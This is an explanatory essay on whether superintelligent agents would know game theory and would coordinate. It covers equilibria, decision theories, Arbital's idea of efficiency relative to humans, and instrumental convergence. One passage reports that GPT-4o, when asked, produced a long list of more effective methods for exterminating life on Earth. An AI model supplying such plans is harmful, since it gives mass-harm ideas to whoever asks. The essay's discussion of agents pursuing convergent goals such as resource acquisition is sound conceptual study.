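# Would a much more intelligent agent already know game theory, and would intelligent agents converge on the same strategic knowledge?

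## What the question asks and the game theory it presupposes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's outcome depends on other agents' choices as well as its own. Examples include chess, elections, wage bargaining and arms races. Most people never learn the theory, and those who do learn it from books and teachers. Would a system far more intelligent than any human need to be taught it? And if two such systems, built by different people for different purposes, were competing for the same thing, would they reason about the conflict in the same way and settle it?

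Answers to these questions often conflate three claims, even though one can be true without the others. The first is that the agent would *know* the results of game theory. The second is that it would *use* those results in deciding how to act. The third, and most consequential, is that different agents would *choose alike* because they share the theory, making either the same choices or at least choices that fit together.

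The claim that an agent knows game theory is different from the claim that it uses it. A lecturer may be able to prove that the only safe way to play rock-paper-scissors against a clever opponent is to pick each option at random a third of the time, yet always open with rock and lose to someone who has noticed the habit. Whether a far more intelligent agent could lapse in this way is part of the dispute.

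Agents that know game theory and use it can still fail to choose alike. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that have to agree on one of three times for a meeting. One assistant's employer likes slot 1 best, the other's likes slot 2 best, and both employers would take slot 3 over no meeting. Each assistant thinks it likely that the other will push for its own favourite but give way to a counterpart that flatly insists. Given that belief, insisting is the right move, so one assistant insists on slot 1, the other insists on slot 2, and the meeting does not happen. Both assistants understood the game and calculated correctly, but each was wrong about the other. Because both insisted, they did in one sense do the same thing, so "choosing alike" has to cover compatible choices as well as identical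 ones.

### What "superintelligent" means here

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Arbital's *Superintelligent* defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, either performs significantly better than all humans or performs as well as possible. The second condition covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where good play forces a draw and more intelligence can't improve on it. The statistician I. J. Good described the same idea as an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.

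Such an agent does not know everything and cannot bring about every outcome it wants, but it is *efficient relative to humans*, meaning that it makes no error a human could predict in advance. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this to beliefs and to actions separately. A superintelligent agent might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could say beforehand that its estimate would be ten per cent too low. It might also follow a plan that turns out badly, but no human could have identified a plan with a better chance of achieving the agent's goals. This definition leaves open how the agent would fare against another agent of the same ability.

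*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "superintelligence" differently. It notes that some definitions concern universal intelligence and others economic impact, but it sets aside the question of thresholds and focuses on how developers build the system. In this paper, a "solipsistic" superintelligence is a system that is extremely good at solving tasks and whose developers treated the rest of the world as something that would not react to it.

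### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player has to choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values a result. Players need not be selfish, since a payoff can reflect how much a player values someone else's welfare or dreads feeling guilty. Payoffs cannot be compared between players, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a payoff of 3 for one player and a payoff of 3 for another are not equal amounts of anything.

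In a game, each player has to predict the choices of others who are also trying to predict that player's choices. Ordinary decisions under uncertainty don't have this circularity. A farmer deciding when to plant, for example, has to predict the weather, but the weather doesn't depend on what anyone expects the farmer to do.

Game theorists deal with this circle by looking for sets of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a *best response* to the others. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against given strategies of the other players. Such a set is called a *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, and no player in it can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

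That proviso matters in matching pennies, where two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who foresees a player's choice can always beat it. In equilibrium, each player picks heads or tails with equal probability, an example of a *mixed strategy*.

Matching pennies is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on the game theory of advanced AI, point out that in two-player zero-sum games any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. This follows from a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. A player can therefore compute one equilibrium strategy and play it without worrying about what the opponent has computed.

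Trade, bargaining and war are *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The guarantee does not hold in general for these games. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other possible outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto-efficient, because one player can gain only at the other's expense. A mixed-motive game can have outcomes that are not Pareto-efficient, including some that are worse for every player than another possible outcome.

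### The Prisoner's Dilemma: one equilibrium, and a bad one

The best-known mixed-motive game takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player can cooperate with the other or defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld use these payoffs, with the row player's number first in each cell:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

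If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for the column player. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient.

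A player can work this out without any beliefs about the opponent. Two agents who know and use the standard theory would make the same choice here, but they would do worse than two agents who had never heard of it, so agreeing on a choice doesn't guarantee a good result.

The standard analysis becomes controversial when the opponent is a copy of the player, a strange case for people but an ordinary one for software. What the player should do then depends on the rule for choosing:

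- *Causal decision theory* weighs what an act causes. Cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate, so an agent that follows this rule defects.
- *Evidential decision theory* weighs what an act is evidence for. Cooperating is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so an agent that follows this rule cooperates.
- *Logical decision theory* weighs what follows from one's decision procedure having a given output. The copy runs the same procedure, so the real options are 3 each or 1 each, and the agent cooperates.

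Philosophers have argued about the conflict between the causal and evidential rules since Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969, without settling it.

### Chicken: several equilibria

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each can yield, by swerving, or dare, by driving straight on.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here the best act depends on what the other driver does. If the other driver yields, daring gives a payoff of 4 and yielding gives 3. If the other driver dares, yielding gives 1 and daring gives 0. Each outcome in which one driver dares and the other yields is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by daring instead.

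There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A driver will randomise between two acts only if both have the same expected payoff; otherwise the driver would simply take the better one. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver dares. Then:

- daring pays 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p*;
- yielding pays 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*.

The two are equal when 4 − 4*p* = 3 − 2*p*, which gives *p* = ½. The game is symmetric, so each driver dares half the time. They randomise independently, so they crash with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Each expects a payoff of 2, less than the 3 each would get if both yielded.

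These figures depend on the payoffs, which vary between authors. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), mutual yielding is worth only 2 to each driver. By the same calculation, each driver then dares two thirds of the time, and they crash in four cases out of nine.

A driver who knows every equilibrium of the game still does not know whether to swerve. Choosing which equilibrium to play when a game has several is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it likes best, both dare and both get 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that AI agents might do the same. Each might pick an equilibrium that is a little better for itself, and the combination might be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. The players need something besides the list of equilibria to lead them to expect the same one.

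Game theorists usually assume that the structure of the game and the rationality of the players are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This requires more than each player knowing them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, yet each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says so aloud, each also knows that the others know, and that the others know this too. Common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality still does not determine what the players will do in Chicken, because daring is rational for a driver who expects the other to yield.

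A driver's expectations depend in turn on its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. By the calculation above, daring is the best response for anyone who puts the chance of the other driver daring below one half. Suppose two drivers have never met and each puts that chance at 40 per cent. Each expects 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from yielding, so both dare and both get 0.

### Who disagrees with whom

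There is disagreement over whether general intelligence is enough for an agent to know game theory. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* holds that an agent efficient relative to humans could use at least any tactic a human can think of, which would seem to include whatever humans have learned through game theory. The opposing view is that knowledge of strategy depends on the data an agent has seen and the history behind it, so intelligence alone does not determine it.

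People who agree that intelligent agents would know the same game theory may still disagree about whether those agents would choose the same strategies. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) disputes several claims about how well very capable AI systems would coordinate. He finds these claims common in the online community around the forum LessWrong, and some of them come from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. DiGiovanni accepts that such systems would converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem. He doubts that they would for bargaining, where agents want different Pareto-efficient outcomes and the best method depends on the other party. He still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he considers the usual arguments for this weak and overconfident.

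Trivedi and colleagues contest what they see as an implicit bet in their field, machine learning, that scaling up capability will eventually bring cooperation as it has brought gains in reasoning and coding. By cooperation they mean the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones, and they think no system can master that as a task on its own. More fundamentally, some supporters of logical decision theory doubt whether highly capable agents would end up using standard game theory at all.

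A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that most of the problems he lists are technical ones in decision theory and bargaining, which AIs should in theory be good at solving, and asked why people couldn't leave them to the AIs. DiGiovanni replied that some of the work can safely wait, but less of it than the commenter thought.

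## The argument that a superintelligent agent would already know game theory

The main argument that a superintelligent agent would know game theory starts from efficiency relative to humans. An agent that is efficient in this sense makes no errors that a human could predict. Arbital defines efficiency separately for beliefs and for actions. An agent may be efficient in chess but not in other domains, or relative to a beginner but not relative to an expert. According to Arbital, calling an agent superintelligent should almost always imply that both its beliefs and its actions are efficient relative to all humans in every domain.

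An agent with efficient beliefs must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses. If humans could consider a useful hypothesis that the agent could not, that hypothesis would sometimes be true, and humans would then predict better than the agent. Similarly, an agent with efficient actions must be able to think of every useful strategy that humans can think of.

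### From efficiency to game theory

Applied to game theory, the argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent is efficient relative to humans in every domain, including mathematics, bargaining and conflict.
2. Suppose a human could name a theorem of game theory that the agent predictably lacks and that would help it achieve its goals.
3. The human must have reached this conclusion by some train of thought, which includes knowing the theorem and seeing that the agent would do better by using it.
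4. Any train of thought open to a human is also open to the agent, so the agent could follow it and fill the gap.
5. Therefore no human can name a useful theorem of game theory that the agent predictably lacks.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. In the hydrogen atom example, the superintelligence should also be able to use any reasoning that would let a human foresee the error, and it would then correct the error itself.

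A parallel rule applies to actions. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence would follow a policy π₀, and a human can think of another policy, π₁, that seems to serve the agent's goals better. In symbols, E[*U* | π₀] < E[*U* | π₁], where *U* measures how far the agent achieves its goals and E is the expected value. Arbital treats the claim as refuted by default. The agent very probably won't follow π₀, though it might not follow π₁ either, since a third policy may be better still. By this rule, a superintelligent agent playing rock-paper-scissors would not keep opening with rock against an opponent who had noticed the habit, because a human can see that randomising does better.

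If the agent did keep playing rock, someone who was sure that it was efficient should suppose that they had misunderstood the game. Arbital discusses a similar case with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it chooses a plan that looks worse than one a human has thought of, then either the human's plan has a hidden flaw or the agent's plan will do unexpectedly well. This reasoning makes the claim hard to test by watching the agent play, because the observer can always explain a blunder away.

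The argument also covers only theorems that some human knows. In 1900 nobody knew von Neumann's theorem of 1928 or Nash's of 1950, so an agent efficient relative to the people of 1900 might have lacked both. Efficiency guarantees that the agent knows at least as much about strategy as humans do. The claim that it would discover the theory unaided needs the further premise that it is better than humans at mathematical discovery. Arbital's definition of superintelligence supplies that premise, because mathematics is a cognitive domain.

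The second step covers only theorems that would help the agent. An agent could act just as well without knowing a theorem that would never change its decisions. The half of the definition about beliefs covers these theorems too. A human who has read a proof of Nash's theorem can be nearly certain it is true. If the agent put the probability at 60 per cent, the human could predict that its estimate was too low, so the agent's beliefs would not be efficient.

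### Market prices and chess programs

Arbital's main analogy for efficient beliefs is the price of a heavily traded share. According to the efficient market hypothesis, such a price already reflects the available information, so nobody can reliably predict its next move. The price can still be badly wrong and later correct sharply, but nobody can reliably foresee the correction. Arbital says that anyone who claims to be able to repeatedly predict 10 per cent moves over a month in the shares of America's largest companies is mistaken.

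*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how prices come to have this property. In its example, an uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he enjoyed playing Super Mario Bros., but the people selling to him have heard of the game too. If nobody in finance had heard of it and the shares cost a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, pushing up the price until there was no more money to make from the discovery. There are exceptions, and some friends of Yudkowsky and Soares made good money by foreseeing what the COVID lockdowns would do to the stock market.

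A market corrects its errors because anyone who spots one can profit by trading on it. An agent that reasons alone has no outsiders with a financial reason to correct its beliefs, so it has to find its errors itself. The market analogy therefore illustrates what efficiency would be like in an agent, but gives little reason to expect it.

Corporations lack this kind of correction too. Investors may know for years that a company is making a mistake, but they cannot make money by correcting it, so the mistake persists. The share price often jumps when the company abandons the mistake or fires its chief executive. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that nobody knows how to combine people's strategic skill efficiently, as prediction markets, where people bet on future events, try to do with forecasts. A large company can employ people who know game theory and still fail to use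 it in its decisions.

For actions, both websites use chess as their example. If Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, makes a move that looks bad, a weaker player should look for what they have missed. This deference makes sense only when the gap in skill is wide. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that an opponent who is only moderately better will usually win but will sometimes make blunders that the weaker player correctly recognizes. Carlsen is efficient relative to most people, but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that can find better moves than his.

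Someone who cannot predict any of Stockfish's moves can still predict that it will win. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains this by saying that a better player knows more truths about the vast set of games that the rules allow. The rules determine which moves win, but no human or program can work out all their consequences. A surprising move from a much stronger player is evidence that the observer had not worked out one of those consequences.

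Game theory fits this account well because its theorems follow from definitions and assumptions. An agent that has those can derive the theorems by thinking alone, whereas it would need measurements to estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. An agent that is better at thinking should be able to derive more theorems, provided that it starts from the same definitions and is interested in the same questions.

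An agent could also read the theory. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* illustrates this with the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to exterminate life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. It reports that in December 2024 GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, produced a long list of more effective methods when asked. The piece answers the objection that GPT-4o got its ideas from the internet by saying that the film's AI was evidently not intelligent enough to try reading the internet. An agent with access to textbooks could learn game theory without rediscovering it. But it would have learned the theory from people, so its knowledge would not be evidence that intelligence is enough without the right data. The efficiency argument applies whether the agent worked out the theory for itself or read it.

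### Whether efficiency is too strong an assumption

Defining efficiency does not show that any given system is efficient. Arbital acknowledges that no known agent's actions are efficient relative to humans, except in very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe.

Even chess programs may not be efficient, and Arbital's pages differ on this. The page on efficiency says that although chess programs are far stronger than any human, some of their apparent mistakes may still be real ones. It says an ordinary player should treat a modern program as efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to think might reasonably not. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* says chess programs were roughly efficient by 2016, because teams of humans and computers were starting to lose to computers playing alone. The page asks readers to supply a source for this claim.

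It also gives 2006 as a date by which chess programs always won. If both dates are roughly right, humans could still help chess programs for about ten years after the programs began always beating them. People can therefore still point out some of an agent's mistakes in a domain where it is clearly superhuman. Arbital also allows for an AI that is far better than human masters, yet has strange weak spots where they can see that its moves are wrong. A system could in principle have such a weak spot in bargaining. The first step of the argument therefore does not follow from the premise that an agent is much more intelligent than people.

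A commenter on Arbital offered a proof meant to close this gap, but one of its assumptions is too weak. The proof assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows it has, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. It concludes that a superintelligence would already have corrected any such error a human could predict, because it could predict that error too. The second assumption doesn't support this conclusion, because someone can be better at a task overall and still miss a particular case that a weaker rival gets right. To make the proof work, the commenter would have to assume that a superintelligence catches every error a human can catch, which is what the commenter set out to prove.

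Another commenter questioned whether this concept of superintelligence was useful. People who discuss advanced AI, the commenter wrote, usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. The commenter thought the concept was sufficient for many interesting conclusions but necessary for almost none of them. As a first step, the commenter was willing to assume only something like beliefs that were efficient relative to an average college graduate.

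One participant in the same discussion replied that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power. They also defended the concept as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish when a human could think of something better. But they conceded that efficiency is a very powerful property and often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

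An agent can know game theory without being efficient. Many college graduates can follow the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. Arbital's scale includes a "high-human" level, at which an AI performs as well as exceptionally competent people and will probably see the strategies that a human sees. An AI at that level with a good library would very likely know the standard results, even if it were not a superintelligence. But assuming only this level of ability does not guarantee that the agent has no gaps in its knowledge, or that it will apply the theory every time it would help.

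### Whether almost any goal would lead an agent to learn game theory

The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect that an agent capable of learning game theory would choose to learn it. In *The superintelligent will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines it as the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful means to their different ends. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, people can predict something about what an intelligent agent will do without knowing its final goal.

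Bostrom's intermediate goals include cognitive enhancement, which means improving the agent's own ability to think. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, published a commentary that also describes this goal as plausible. The case for strategic knowledge is similar. A paperclip maximiser has to buy steel from suppliers who want a higher price, and an AI that runs a hospital has to negotiate with insurers. Each could get more of what it wants by understanding how the other side will respond, even if it doesn't care about game theory for its own sake. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi, on a computer nobody else wants to use, has much less reason to study bargaining.

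Critics doubt that the thesis holds as widely as its supporters suppose. One objection concerns whether an observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's desires could still predict its choices. If the agent has *N* possible acts, an observer with no information would give each a probability of 1/*N*. An act is convergent in a weak sense if the observer should give it a higher probability than that. According to the objection, most of the usual examples fail even this modest test, and an observer should give no better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires will choose to enhance its own thinking.

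One answer to this criticism is that it relies on models without acts comparable to those on Bostrom's list. Acquiring resources or ability helps an agent pursue its goals later, so a model in which the agent chooses only once leaves out the benefit. For knowledge, this answer seems right but limited. An agent that will negotiate for years may benefit many times from an hour spent studying game theory, while an agent with a single decision to make would lose that hour. The argument for learning game theory is therefore strongest for long-lived agents that often deal with others, and much weaker for agents in general.

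An agent can also have a reason to want knowledge without having it. Generals and diplomats had good reason to want a mathematical theory of conflict long before von Neumann published his theorem. Instrumental convergence explains why an agent would want to learn game theory, but the efficiency argument is needed to show that it could.

### Minsky's argument that different minds find the same ideas

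Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different reason to expect intelligent agents to share knowledge. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that humans could converse with aliens, provided that the aliens were motivated to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways.

Minsky had two arguments for this. The first was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals to manage these limited resources. The second, which he called sparseness, was that certain ideas are far simpler than anything else that could do a similar job, so almost any evolving intelligence will come across them. He suggested arithmetic, causal reasoning and economics as examples but worked out only the arithmetic case.

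Part of Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols according to a finite set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing every possible machine, starting with the simplest, and examined the first few thousand. Some just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did something interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, repeatedly, which is a basic form of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind searching through simple processes would find this kind of counting many times before it found a similar but different process, because even the simplest of those would be much more complicated.

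Minsky also argued that nobody can make a small change to arithmetic. If someone tries to leave out the number 4 and declares that 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything else is adjusted to fit, the result is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. If someone instead treats two numbers as the same, such as 139 and 145, then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Systems like this have uses in mathematics, but not for keeping track of real things.

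Minsky's search got only as far as counting, which is far simpler than game theory. He called his arguments "very weak" and thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and with controlling their surroundings. He was also cautious about methods of reasoning more elaborate than arithmetic. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theory of problem-solving, a system makes progress by replacing a hard problem with easier ones. Minsky found it hard to imagine intelligence evolving without this method, but he saw no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must use it.

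Some parts of game theory seem to have the rigidity that Minsky found in arithmetic. In matching pennies, a player who picks heads and tails with equal probability wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. Any agent that works out how often such a player will win must get the same answer, regardless of the agent's origins. The idea of a best response is also so simple that an agent that thinks about other agents' choices could hardly miss it.

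Sparseness seems to apply less to decision rules than to arithmetic. Causal and evidential decision theory are both simple, neither is far more complicated than the other, and they agree about most everyday decisions. If sparseness applied to them as it does to counting, they should be the same rule, yet they give opposite advice about playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. Different minds might therefore find the same theorems and still disagree about how to use them to make decisions.

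### Playing well without a concept of equilibrium

An agent can also play a game perfectly without knowing any game theory. A device that flips a fair coin has no concept of a game or an opponent, but it plays the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies. If its opponent picks heads with probability *q*, the coins match with probability ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½, so no opponent can gain an advantage over it.

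Equilibrium play is also not always efficient relative to humans. If the opponent always picks heads, the coin-flipping device still wins only half the time, while a human who notices the pattern can win every round. An efficient agent would notice it too and stop randomising. It would need to know both the theorem and something about this particular opponent.

The part of Arbital's definition about actions covers only the results of an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. Arbital even recommends imagining a paperclip maximiser as a time machine that always produces the output leading to the most paperclips, rather than as a mind. Such a machine would bargain superbly without understanding bargaining. Efficient action is therefore more direct support for the claim that an agent would behave as if it used game theory than for the claim that it would know the theory.

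Minsky gives examples of animals that show competence without understanding. He writes that no bird discovered how to fly, because evolution did that over a trillion bird-years, and that an oriole builds its nest with machinery its genes provide. He does not count this as intelligence, because the machinery cannot solve a wide range of new problems. The same distinction limits the objection from coins and time machines. A system that plays one game can rely on a habit or a table of moves, but a system that must play unfamiliar games needs some general method, and a concept like best response is a compact one.

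A superintelligence in Arbital's sense also has to be efficient at mathematics, so it must be able to state and prove Nash's theorem at least as well as any human. The objection is therefore more serious for specialised systems than for an agent efficient in every domain. But even an agent that can prove the theorem may use some other method to decide how to act in a negotiation.

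## The argument that knowledge depends on data and history, not intelligence alone

Arbital's definition of superintelligence describes what an agent can already do. But people also use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, and an agent can be very good at learning while knowing very little. Those who think strategic knowledge depends on data and history usually use the word in this second sense.

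### Learning capacity and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that standard definitions of intelligence conflate the ability to learn with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. If an expert scientist lost the ability to form long-term memories but kept solving hard problems, people would still call the scientist intelligent.

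Learning and competence are closely linked in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them. A released AI system can be fixed software that does its job without learning anything more. The rewards that shape its behaviour in training play no part in its performance afterwards.

Drexler is mainly interested in how people could control AI systems, but the distinction also matters for game theory. A superintelligence knows game theory by definition if "superintelligent" describes competence, as it does for Arbital. If the word means better than humans at learning, a superintelligence could know no game theory, like a gifted child who has never come across the subject.

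Developers can also copy knowledge from one AI system to another, without instruction or study, so two systems might know the same game theory only because they share software. Their agreement would then not be evidence that intelligence leads different agents to the same ideas.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala also treats intelligence as the ability to learn from very few observations which actions will bring the most reward. A more intelligent agent needs fewer observations, but it still needs some.

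Sotala draws on research about human experts, who need both practice and feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau listed experts who perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians, and others who perform badly, including court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether it rained. An intelligence analyst often faces a situation unlike any before it and may never learn whether the analysis was right.

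This matters for strategy because some conflicts provide much more feedback than others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, describe both poker and warfare as uncertain but regular enough that the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. But a poker player can play thousands of hands in a year, while a general may fight in only one or two wars. An agent that had to learn about war from its own experience would have little data, however quickly it learned.

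Good reasoning can make up for some missing experience. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the topics. Tetlock scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, with random guessing at 0.5. The superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. Sotala concludes that prediction has limits, but that humans are probably not close to them and AI could do substantially better.

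These limits apply much more to predicting opponents than to proving theorems. Nobody can work out from first principles whether a particular government will back down in a crisis. An agent with very little data could therefore know Nash's theorem and still be poor at predicting what anyone will do.

Other writers emphasise that even excellent knowledge may not be enough to win. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. Erik Hoel's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a chess game in which the superintelligence has only its king and pawns, so an ordinary player with a full set of pieces could beat it. Hoel also thinks that great human players with a 30-second head start could probably beat a superintelligence consistently at the computer game StarCraft. These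 examples show that an agent can know the best strategy and still lose, but they are not evidence that it would fail to know the strategy.

### How much an agent could infer from little data

*That Alien Message*, a short story that Yudkowsky published in 2008, suggests that a very intelligent agent needs far fewer observations to learn than people suppose. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, delivering one bit per second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, and scientists spend the next ten years studying the 4,194,304 bits they received. One of their two leading theories is that the bits are a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space.

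The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to show that this theory fits and its rival doesn't. The third picture forces a major revision of the physics, and the fourth adds little. The pictures come from aliens who live much more slowly than humans and never realise how much the humans have worked out. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis.

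In theory, this kind of inference is limited because each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Even so, about 20 perfectly informative bits could pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies that most of those bits are not informative about the question. The rule for updating probabilities shows why. For two theories *A* and *B*, and data *D*:

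P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)]

The left side is how much more likely *A* is than *B* after the agent sees the data. The first term on the right is how much more likely *A* was beforehand, and the second is how much more likely the data is under *A* than under *B*. If both theories predict the same video, the second term is 1, so the agent can watch a million frames without learning anything about which theory is true.

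According to titotal, a falling apple leaves the agent in roughly this position. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but if the agent watches two apples fall side by side, it sees them move only downwards. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built apparatus that kept out the wind.

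The agent would also have simpler explanations for what it saw. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times more massive than anything in the picture. The world in the video might also not be real. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

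One response is that an agent with enormous computing power could search through all the short programs that might have generated the video. A program for general relativity might take less than a kilobyte, and a few images contain far more data. But Newton's theory takes even less code, and the extra data helps the agent choose between the theories only if their predictions about it differ. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another response to the story, argues that an agent could not work out from three frames which of infinitely many possible universes it lives in, and that even titotal probably overstates how many the frames would rule out.

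The dispute is partly about what Yudkowsky meant. He says the agent would be considering general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability. The weaker claim, that the agent would be considering the theory, is plausible. titotal agrees that a superintelligence would have no trouble with the mathematics, and the accelerating spaceship is close to a thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to the theory. But titotal makes a good case against the stronger claim, because the agent would have no evidence to favour general relativity over simpler theories. titotal also accepts that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws of physics much faster than they did.

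Titotal's objection applies less to game theory than to physics. Yudkowsky points out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had any use for them, and an agent could derive game theory in advance in the same way. But it needs evidence to work out which game it is playing. Suppose it sees another negotiator make a concession. The negotiator might be desperate for a deal or setting a trap. Both explanations fit what the agent has seen, and it may not be able to tell which is right by thinking harder.

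### Why people took so long to discover game theory

People discovered game theory surprisingly late if it needs no special observations. People as intelligent as those alive today bargained, gambled and fought wars for thousands of years without it. Historians often start with Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Zermelo usually gets credit for the result that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. In 1921 Émile Borel published the first of several notes on games in which players choose strategies at random. Von Neumann's theorem followed in 1928 and Nash's in 1950.

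James Waldegrave and Antoine Augustin Cournot had found pieces of the theory much earlier, but neither man's work led his contemporaries to a general theory. In 1713 Waldegrave worked out the best way to randomise in a two-player card game called le Her. He didn't extend the method to other games, and he worried that choosing at random didn't fit the usual rules of play. In 1838 Cournot, an economist, analysed two competing producers, each choosing how much to sell given the other's output. Economists now call his solution a Nash equilibrium.

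Evolution by natural selection, like game theory, is a simple idea that people took a long time to find. Hoel says that someone could have worked it out just by thinking about it, and that it took so long because people find it hard to think about processes with no goal. Whatever the reason, very able people can miss an idea for centuries even when they have all the observations they need.

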